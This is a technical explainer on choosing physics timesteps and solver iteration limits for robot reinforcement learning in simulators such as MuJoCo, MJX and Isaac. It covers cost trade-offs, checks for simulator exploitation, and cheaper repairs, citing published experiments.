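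Parts in assembly tasks fit together so closely that even a short movement can matter. In *IndustReal*, Tang and colleagues use a timestep of 8.3 ms. A peg moving at only 60 mm/s travels 0.5 mm in that time, which is the whole clearance of their tightest holes. They chose the timestep based on their computing resources, so it does not show what timestep insertion needs.

Real hardware often determines how many times a second the policy acts. In the Playground paper, Zakka and colleagues lowered the control frequency of the LEAP Hand, a low-cost robot hand, from 150 to 20 Hz because the hand's USB driver caused jitter at higher rates. In another task, a policy turns a block by directly controlling a Franka arm's torques 200 times a second. A physics step can't be longer than a control step, so that task needs a timestep of 5 ms or less, even if its contacts are easy to simulate.

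### Muscles and small animals

Wei and colleagues chose a 2 ms timestep to keep both the muscles and the contacts of their simulated human body numerically stable. A simulated muscle's activation, which determines how hard it pulls, gradually approaches the commanded level at a rate set by a time constant τ. With a simple explicit update, each timestep h closes a fraction h/τ of the remaining gap. The exact fraction is 1 − e^(−h/τ) if τ stays constant during the step.

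In their model, τ is 5 ms when a fully relaxed muscle starts to contract.

| Timestep | Gap closed by the simple update | Gap closed in the exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 20% | 18% |
| 2 ms | 40% | 33% |
| 5 ms | 100% | 63% |

At the 5 ms timestep common for walking robots, the muscle would reach the commanded activation in a single step, and most of the delay the model should reproduce would disappear. The simple activation update would still be stable, since it diverges only above 2τ, or 10 ms, so the need for 2 ms probably comes from the muscle forces or the contacts.

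Muscles don't always require a small timestep. The worm in *MIMIC-MJX* has 95 muscle-driven actuators but runs with a 10 ms timestep, and its policy acts only ten times a second. The fruit fly has torque motors and a 0.2 ms timestep, 50 times shorter. Both use the same solver, limited to four solver iterations and four line-search iterations. Across the paper's five models, the timestep varies much more than the iteration limits, which are all between four and six.

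The fly simulation runs 5,000 physics steps per simulated second, the same as flybody, an earlier CPU-based fruit-fly simulation that Zhang and colleagues compare with their own. They don't explain why a fly needs so many. Body size is one possible reason, because the natural swing rate of a hanging leg is proportional to 1/√length, so a 1 mm leg swings about 32 times as fast as a 1 m leg. The small timestep slows the simulation even though each physics step is fast. With 4,096 environments on an RTX 5090, the fly's physics step took less than a third as long as the rat's, but the fly simulation covered only about a third as much simulated time per real second as the rat simulation.

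Some of the published solver settings are inconsistent. The main configuration table lists MuJoCo's conjugate-gradient solver for the rat, but the speed benchmark uses the Newton solver, which does more work per iteration. The fly's limit is four solver iterations in one place and five in another. For anyone repeating the work, the released code for the specific experiment is a better source for these values.

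Zhang and colleagues also raised the solver's iteration limit for one of the rat's later tasks, climbing out of a bowl with uneven sides. The limit is ten iterations, compared with five for running on flat ground, and the timestep stays at 2 ms. Harder contacts on the slope could explain the higher limit, but the paper gives no reason and doesn't compare the two limits on the same task.

### Playground's changes for MJX

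The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. When Zakka and colleagues moved it to the JAX version of MJX for Playground, they changed many of the model files "for performance". The table gives three examples of the new, low iteration limits. The last column uses the earlier count of three line-search evaluations per trial, plus two at the start of each solver iteration.

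| Model | New timestep | Solver limit | Line-search limit | Most line-search evaluations per physics step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo defaults, for comparison | — | 100 | 50 | 15,200 |
| Cart and pole | Not changed | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Pendulum | 10 ms | 4 | 8 | 104 |
| Two-legged walker | 5 ms | 2 | 5 | 34 |

The real saving is smaller than the last column suggests, because the solver usually stops before 100 iterations. The new limits mainly prevent a few difficult environments from delaying the whole batch, and they shorten the line search, which always runs its full length in this version of MJX.

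Five models have a new timestep: the humanoid, the pendulum, the walker, a swimmer and a two-joint arm that reaches for a target. The new timesteps range from 3 to 10 ms, all longer than MuJoCo's 2 ms default. The paper doesn't list the original timesteps, which may have differed from the default, so it doesn't show which ones became longer or by how much.

Many models also had contacts removed. The walker's solver receives at most four contact points, and the swimmer and a simulated fish have no collisions. These changes save time in the JAX version, whose speed depends on the number of possible contacts. They also make low iteration limits easier to use, since the solver has fewer forces to find. The walker's limit of two iterations could therefore give much worse physics in a model with many more contacts.

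Most of the converted tasks train in under 10 minutes on one GPU. Zakka and colleagues didn't compare policies trained with the old and new settings, so the training results don't show how much the changes reduce accuracy. They also left out ten tasks, including all those with a dog or an object-handling arm. The low limits may not work for those more complicated bodies and contacts.

### Why a common setting can still allow exploitation

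A setting becomes common because policies learn with it in a reasonable time. This is useful evidence for the setting, but a policy that exploits the simulator also earns reward and looks successful during training. The way researchers choose settings also often favours coarse physics. Rudin and colleagues looked for the longest stable timestep, and Zakka and colleagues changed the Control Suite models for speed. Neither paper reports whether finer physics would have changed what the policies learned.

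A test on a real robot is better evidence, because a policy that depends on physically impossible forces should fail there. ANYmal walked up and down real stairs after training with a 5 ms timestep. But Rudin and colleagues also varied the ground friction, pushed the robots at random and penalised high torques, sudden joint movements and collisions. Even then, policies often dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low until the researchers adjusted the reward. The successful transfer is evidence that this combination of settings works for walking. It is much weaker evidence that a 5 ms timestep would work for a user who rewards the robot for jumping.

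The simulated rat's gait depended heavily on the training method. In a task that rewarded only a target running speed, a policy trained from scratch moved in an unnatural, jittery way, while one built on the controller trained to imitate real rats had a much more natural gait. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the jitter relied on errors in the simulated physics, so it may have been physically possible. Replaying it at a finer timestep would help determine this.

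A smaller timestep doesn't correct errors caused by leaving contacts out of the simulation. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues simulate contacts only between the animal's extremities and the ground, which they acknowledge affects behaviours such as grooming. The rat learns to imitate grooming, but its paws can't press against its face.

A shorter timestep does not always prevent unrealistic behavior. The RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark uses a shorter timestep and more position iterations than Isaac Gym does by default, but Zhou and colleagues still found cans flying out of baskets in it.

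A released configuration may also leave no room for additional contacts or constraints. Playground's G1 task allows 8 contacts and 90 constraints per environment on MuJoCo Warp. Al-Hafez and colleagues found that a standing robot reaches both limits exactly, so they raised them to 16 and 128 for their speed tests. If a user copies the original file and lets the robot's hands touch the ground, the simulator may leave out some of the contact forces unless the user also raises the limits.

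## Setting the timestep and iteration count within a compute budget

A configuration from a similar task is a good starting point, but the user still has to check its physics against the new reward. The procedure below does this and leaves finer settings until cheaper repairs have failed:

1. Start from a configuration that works for a similar robot and task.
2. Decide how much penetration, energy gain and constraint error the task can tolerate.
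3. Find the coarsest timestep and iteration count that stay within these limits, under violent actions as well as ordinary ones.
4. If a setting fails, find the cause and try a repair that addresses it directly.
5. If the problem remains, measure how much the next finer setting adds to training time.
6. Stop refining when a finer setting no longer changes any behaviour that matters.

### How much error the task can tolerate

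The limits on simulation error should be based on the reward. For the 12 kg jumping robot described earlier, a tolerance of 1 cm in jump height allows about 1.2 J of unexplained energy. In peg insertion, penetration has to stay below the clearance, because a peg that can sink 0.5 mm into the wall may enter a hole it should have missed.

Constraint error is how much the motion breaks a rule the solver should enforce. For example, a foot might slide when friction should hold it. Even a slip of 5 mm/s moves a standing robot 10 cm in a 20-second episode.

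A policy can repeat a small energy error many times, so the error also needs a limit per second. If each footfall adds 0.1 J and a trotting robot makes eight footfalls a second, the robot gains 0.8 W that its motors did not supply.

Soft contacts overlap by design, so the penetration limit should apply only to the overlap beyond what a very fine simulation of the same scene produces. Energy also drifts in a correct simulation, and no setting would pass an energy limit below that drift. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) tested a method for finding wrong masses and lengths in a simulator, and the smallest error the method could locate depended on the size of this drift.

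### Finding the coarsest setting that passes

A 20 ms control step divides evenly into physics steps of 10, 5, 4, 2.5, 2 or 1 ms. The user can try these from coarse to fine with a generous iteration count, keep the first one that meets every limit, and then lower the iteration count until the simulation violates one. The user can also try the next shorter timestep with fewer iterations, which sometimes meets the limits with less compute.

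A policy trained on a similar task can supply ordinary actions. For violent actions, the user can command full motor torque in alternating directions, drop the robot from a height, press its limbs together and replay states from early in training. The worst result matters more than the average because training can reinforce an action that produces even a rare error. With 4,096 environments and a 5 ms timestep, one simulated minute contains about 49 million physics steps, so an error that occurs once in a million steps appears about 49 times.

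A stricter test is to train a policy briefly with a simulation error, such as unexplained energy, as the reward. If the policy soon learns to produce large errors, a policy trained on the real reward may do so too.

### A rail vehicle that ran smoothly only at 150 Hz

Knowing that a simulation fails a limit is not enough to tell which setting to change. In *Improving RTF with high physics time steps*, NVIDIA forum user leolamigo0628 described a simulation of five factory vehicles that hang from rails on small wheels. It ran at 150 physics steps per second with two position iterations and one velocity iteration. The vehicles moved smoothly, but the simulation was slower than real time.

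NVIDIA staff suggested 100 steps per second with four position and two velocity iterations, along with simpler collision shapes and no self-collisions. The user made these changes, and three faults appeared:

- Guide wheels passed through the rail where the track was suspended.
- Vehicles stuttered and bounced at the joints between straight rail segments.
- Vehicles slowed down on curves as if something were holding them back.

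The new settings gave the solver more passes per simulated second, 600 instead of 450, so too few iterations were probably not the cause. The vehicles ran smoothly again when the user restored the 150 Hz rate and kept the other suggested changes, which suggests that the timestep was the cause.

According to the staff, the wheels moved too far between collision searches. At 1 m/s, a wheel travels 10 mm per step at 100 Hz and 6.7 mm at 150 Hz. But they attributed the stutter to wheels catching on the edges between box-shaped colliders, and the drag on curves to abrupt changes in contact direction between mesh triangles. The shorter timestep only hid these two faults. The staff proposed merging the rail segments and using smoother collision shapes, but no one in the thread reported whether this worked.

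The scene had five vehicles and no learning, so its speeds are a poor guide to training speed. The method of restoring one setting at a time is useful because it separated the effect of the timestep from that of the iteration count in a single run.

### Repairs that cost less than a finer setting

A smaller timestep slows every environment at every moment, even if the problem comes from one badly shaped part. These repairs are more selective:

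| Repair | Problem it addresses | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler collision shapes | Too many contacts, wheels or feet catching on edges | Loses detail that gripping or insertion may need |
| Corrected robot and object models | Colliders that overlap from the start, wrong masses | Takes manual work and changes the task, so old results are no longer comparable |
| Implicit integration of damping | Joints that shake or explode without any contact | Slows joints too little or too much at long timesteps, and does not correct contacts |
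| Depenetration limit | Overlapping bodies that fly apart | Leaves bodies overlapping for longer and can make other tasks harder |
| Discarding or down-weighting episodes with deep penetration | Reward earned through overlap | Leaves the physics wrong and wastes some experience |

NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Performance Optimization Handbook* ranks boxes, spheres, capsules and planes as the fastest collision shapes, followed by convex meshes. Cylinders roll smoothly but take longer to compute than convex meshes with few corners. The handbook recommends a cylinder or sphere for a wheel, and a box is often enough for the body of a mobile robot. It also suggests turning off self-collisions where they are unnecessary, but a robot hand needs them because its fingers would otherwise pass through each other.

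Errors in the robot model can look like solver errors. NVIDIA's *Robot Simulation Tips* warns that a robot's overlapping colliders can make it "explode", and recommends collision filters for parts that should never collide, such as a finger and its own rubber pad. If the model gives no mass, the simulator estimates one from the part's volume and a density of 1,000 kg/m³. A solid aluminium part then weighs 63% less than it should. If that part carries a heavy load, the ratio of the load's mass to the part's mass is too high, and an iterative contact solver converges more slowly than it would with the correct mass.

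Starting positions need the same check. Zhou and colleagues found that 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states in LIBERO, a benchmark for robot arms, had objects sunk into the floor or table by up to 37.7 mm. In this case, the objects came to rest before the policy acted, and the scores barely changed.

Extra damping or friction helps stabilize a simulation, but Tang and colleagues found that such terms, chosen without reference to the real robot, contributed to positioning errors on hardware. Carefully removing them solved part of the problem.

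A simulator can also shorten the timestep only during contact. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) adds adaptive timesteps to MJX. In a test with 20 environments, each containing one falling ball, each environment's timestep shrank only when its ball hit the ground. The plot of this test shows timesteps but not running times. A batched loop in JAX generally runs until its slowest member finishes, so the saving could be small with thousands of walking robots.

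### Weighting policy updates by penetration

The method that Tang and colleagues developed for *IndustReal* leaves the physics unchanged and instead reduces the influence of episodes in which the physics was clearly wrong. It works as follows:

1. Choose 1,000 points on and inside the peg.
2. Use the positions of the peg and the hole to find which points lie inside the solid material around the hole.
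3. Record the greatest depth d reached during the episode.
4. If d exceeds 1 mm, leave the episode's return (its total reward) out of the policy update.
5. Otherwise, multiply the return by 1 − tanh(d/s), where s is a chosen depth.

If s were 1 mm, an episode without overlap would keep its full return. An episode with 0.25 mm of overlap would keep 76%, one with 0.5 mm would keep 54%, and one with 1 mm would keep 24%.

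Tang and colleagues tested four versions of the training, each with five random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. Only the version with both rules succeeded in more than 40% of trials, reaching 85–88%. All four versions also used a new distance-based reward and a gradual increase in difficulty, so the two rules were not sufficient on their own. On a real robot, the complete system fully inserted pegs in 46 of 60 attempts, but this test did not isolate the effect of the weighting.

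The method checks only the pair of objects the user selects, so a policy could still exploit contact between the peg and the gripper. If most early episodes exceed the cutoff, the policy has little to learn from. Returns must be positive, because multiplying a negative return by a number below one would make an episode with penetration look better.

### Pricing the next setting and deciding when to stop

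If the limits still fail after these repairs, the training-time formula gives the price of the next finer setting.

A different engine may need less compute time than a finer setting. *∇Mimic* (2026), a paper on training humanoids to imitate recorded movements, timed one control step for 4,096 copies of the Unitree G1 on an RTX PRO 6000. MuJoCo Warp took 6.2 ms. Isaac Lab took about twice as long with the Newton engine (12.9 ms), and between 27.5 and 54.1 ms with PhysX. Switching engines changes the contact model, though, so the user has to repeat the accuracy tests and usually retune the task.

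To decide when to stop refining the timestep and iteration count, the user can test finished policies at the current setting and the next finer one, then compare success, each reward term and the measured errors. If the differences are smaller than those between random seeds, and a few policies trained at the finer setting behave no differently, further refinement is a poor use of the compute budget. One test at a much finer setting can reveal an error that the two neighbouring settings share.

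In *∇Mimic*, raising the solver iterations from 10 to 100 had no measurable effect on the scores of policies trained with another method, InstantTrack. Leaving self-collisions out of training mattered far more for these policies. They scored 0.87 out of 1 without self-collisions and 0.75 with them, and differences in collision shapes accounted for about 0.02. The comparison used finished policies, so training with 100 iterations might still have produced different ones.

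If the compute budget runs out before the simulation meets the limits, the task may have to change. Lower torque limits or a penalty on fast impacts can keep the policy away from motions the simulator handles badly, but they may also exclude useful behaviour.

### Three ways to spend extra computation

Suppose a training run takes one billion control steps, a fine setting takes eight times as long to simulate as a coarse one, and simulation takes up 60% of training time at the coarse setting.

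| Approach | Simulation cost | Training time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse throughout | 1 | 1 | May reward exploitation without anyone noticing |
| Fine throughout | 8 | 5.2 | Leaves less of the budget for seeds and reward changes |
| Coarse for 90% of the steps, then fine | 1.7 | 1.42 | The policy may not recover from what it learned earlier |
| Coarse, with one million control steps of fine checks | 1.008 | 1.005 | Detects exploitation but does not prevent it |

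The checks use as much compute as eight million coarse steps, which is 0.8% of the compute for one billion coarse steps. Using the fine setting throughout takes eight times as much simulation compute.

The 0.8% figure holds only if the checks fill the GPU as well as training does. Twenty checks of 50 episodes, each lasting 1,000 control steps, also add up to one million steps. But at the speeds Al-Hafez and colleagues measured for mjlab, these small batches would take about 13 minutes, compared with 53 minutes for the simulation in the whole training run. A single check with 1,000 environments would take about one minute. A second GPU or a CPU can test saved policies while training continues.

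Testing on more episodes is also more likely to catch rare exploits. If a policy exploits an error in 1% of episodes, there is a 61% chance that the exploit will appear in none of 50 test episodes. With 1,000 episodes, that chance is almost zero.

When a check fails, returning to an earlier policy and continuing with the same settings will probably produce the same exploit again, because the coarse simulator still rewards it. The user has to repair the error or refine the physics before resuming training. Frequent checks limit how much training is lost.

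Using fine settings throughout training is safest when physics takes little of the training time, or when the coarse setting fails its limits under ordinary actions. If the coarse setting fails only rarely, it is suitable for training with checks. Fine-tuning makes sense when a check shows that the policy is mostly sound but needs to adapt.

### Experiments that mix coarse and fine physics

Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (*Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained two walking robots in Isaac Lab with coarse and fine physics, keeping the control step at 20 ms in both.

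| Setting | H1 humanoid, fine | H1, coarse | ANYmal-D quadruped, fine | ANYmal-D, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics timestep | 2 ms | 10 ms | 2 ms | 2.5 ms |
| Position iterations | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Velocity iterations | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-collisions | On | Off | On | Off |
| Collision shapes | Full | Simplified | Full | Simplified |

Policies trained only with coarse physics worked well in the fine simulation for ANYmal-D, whose timestep hardly changed. For the humanoid on rough terrain, policies from three of the six seeds transferred poorly. Several settings changed together, so the experiment can't show which one caused the failures.

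Fine-tuning did not reliably solve the problem when fine data was scarce. Liu and colleagues took humanoid policies with 8,000 iterations of coarse training and trained them for another 8,000 in a few fine environments. With 8 or 16 fine environments, ordinary PPO collapsed to almost no reward. They did not test fine-tuning with the usual 4,096 environments, where updates would be much less noisy. A user with enough memory should therefore prefer a short period with many fine environments to a long one with very few.

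Their own method uses both kinds of physics in every update. For each short fine run, it starts a coarse run from the same state with the same random variation in the actions. It also collects many independent coarse runs, then calculates

corrected result = fine result + c × (paired coarse result − average coarse result)

where c is usually negative. If the fine run was lucky, its coarse partner was probably lucky too, and the correction removes part of that luck. With the best c, and an exact coarse average, the variance falls by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between paired results.

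The method outperformed PPO trained only on fine data in 14 of 16 combinations of task and fine-data budget. On the humanoid rough-terrain task, at the three smallest budgets, it matched PPO trained on 16 times as much fine data. Simply pooling coarse and fine data helped ANYmal-D but gave no clear gain for the humanoid. The experiments measured data in samples rather than hours, and the version that divided a budget between the two simulators assumed that fine runs took ten times as much compute as coarse ones.

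The best number of coarse runs per fine run, under simplified assumptions, is

√(cost ratio × ρ² / (1 − ρ²))

but never less than one. With a cost ratio of 8 and a correlation of 0.9, this gives 5.8 coarse runs for each fine one, and 43% less variance than spending the same budget on fine runs alone. With a correlation of 0.5, the best ratio is 1.6, and the variance is 9% higher than with fine runs alone. Mixing therefore pays only if the coarse simulation predicts the fine one well.

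Another option is to refine the simulation gradually during training. In *Progressive-Resolution Policy Distillation*, Kadokawa, Tahara and Matsubara (2024) trained a robot to dig rocks out of simulated soil, starting with large soil particles and moving to smaller ones in stages. Training took 90 minutes, compared with 600 minutes at the finest resolution throughout, and success rates were similar. The intermediate stages helped to avoid failed transfers. The experiment changed particle size, not the timestep, so the saving may be different for a walking robot.

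Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, argue that accurate physics can make early learning harder for a heavy humanoid. Its joints need high controller gains, so random exploration quickly reaches the motors' torque limits. They first trained the Apollo humanoid in a simplified Isaac Lab model without joint friction, delays or torque limits. They then trained a neural network to predict the resulting body movements, and a second policy to imitate those movements in a more accurate MuJoCo model. The second policy ran on the real robot without further training. The method requires two training runs, and the evidence for it is one case study without a measured comparison.

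Changing simulators can also change the relative sizes of the reward terms. When Fu and colleagues moved their humanoid task from MuJoCo to Isaac Lab, they raised the weight of the smoothness term by a factor of 50 to 60 to match its original size per step, but the improvement in smoothness still did not transfer.

### Checks in a second simulator

A finer version of the same simulator has the same collision shapes, masses and software bugs, so testing in it can miss errors that another engine would reveal. Learned simulators, which are neural networks that predict a robot's motion from recorded data, provide the most extreme example. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained policies for ANYmal D in such simulators. In the versions built from a single network, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. In a physics simulator, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes.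 The recordings contained no falls, so the networks had not learned to predict them.

Conventional simulators often agree much more closely. In *UniLab*, Jia and colleagues trained policies in MotrixSim and in a version of MuJoCo, then tested each policy in the other simulator. Success stayed at 100% for walking, dancing and a wall flip. For a shuttle run, it fell from 97% and 100% in the training simulators to 92% and 91% in the other simulator. *∇Mimic* found no measurable loss in performance when its fully trained policies moved from its own engine to MuJoCo Warp. Both engines used the same robot model and ten solver iterations, so the comparison was a good check of the software but a weak test of those shared settings.

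A policy can perform worse in a second simulator even if it did not exploit errors in the first. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) trained a humanoid to stand up in Isaac Lab and tested it in MuJoCo, whose default friction and damping were stricter. The robot always recovered without pushes, but succeeded in fewer than 25% of trials from lying or sitting when pushes exceeded 100 N. Strong pushes are difficult in any simulator, so this result is not evidence that the policy exploited simulator errors. Testing for exploitation requires applying the same pushes in both simulators and measuring the suspected error.

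*Booster Lab* (2026) routinely tests each humanoid walking policy in two other simulators, MuJoCo and then Webots, before running it on the robot. Failures at any stage can lead to changes in the training motions, random variation or simulation settings before the next training run.

### Signs of a poor choice

| Sign | Possible causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A standing robot jitters | Explicit damping, an unfinished solve, overlapping colliders | Lift the robot off the ground, then change the timestep and iterations separately |
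| An object suddenly moves faster than the robot or gravity could make it | Rapid separation of overlapping bodies | Inspect the overlap in the previous physics steps and try a depenetration limit |
| Reward disappears at a finer timestep | Exploitation, dependence on coarse physics, changed reward terms | Compare the reward terms, then train new policies at the finer timestep |
| The solver reaches its iteration limit at almost every step | A low limit, an unreachable tolerance, a few very difficult environments | Raise the limit and check whether forces and motion change |
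| A costly setting gives no measurable gain | Physics finer than the task needs, or an error that the setting does not affect | Return to the next coarser setting and repeat the violent-action and fine-setting tests |

A solver that always stops at its iteration limit is not necessarily inaccurate. Reaching the limit is normal in PhysX, and in MuJoCo Warp a single difficult environment can cause it.

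An unnecessarily small timestep or high iteration count is easy to miss because the robot moves well and nothing fails. Testing one coarser setting, with a larger timestep or fewer iterations, whenever the robot model, reward or engine changes takes a few minutes. If it passes, the saved GPU time can go toward running more random seeds.
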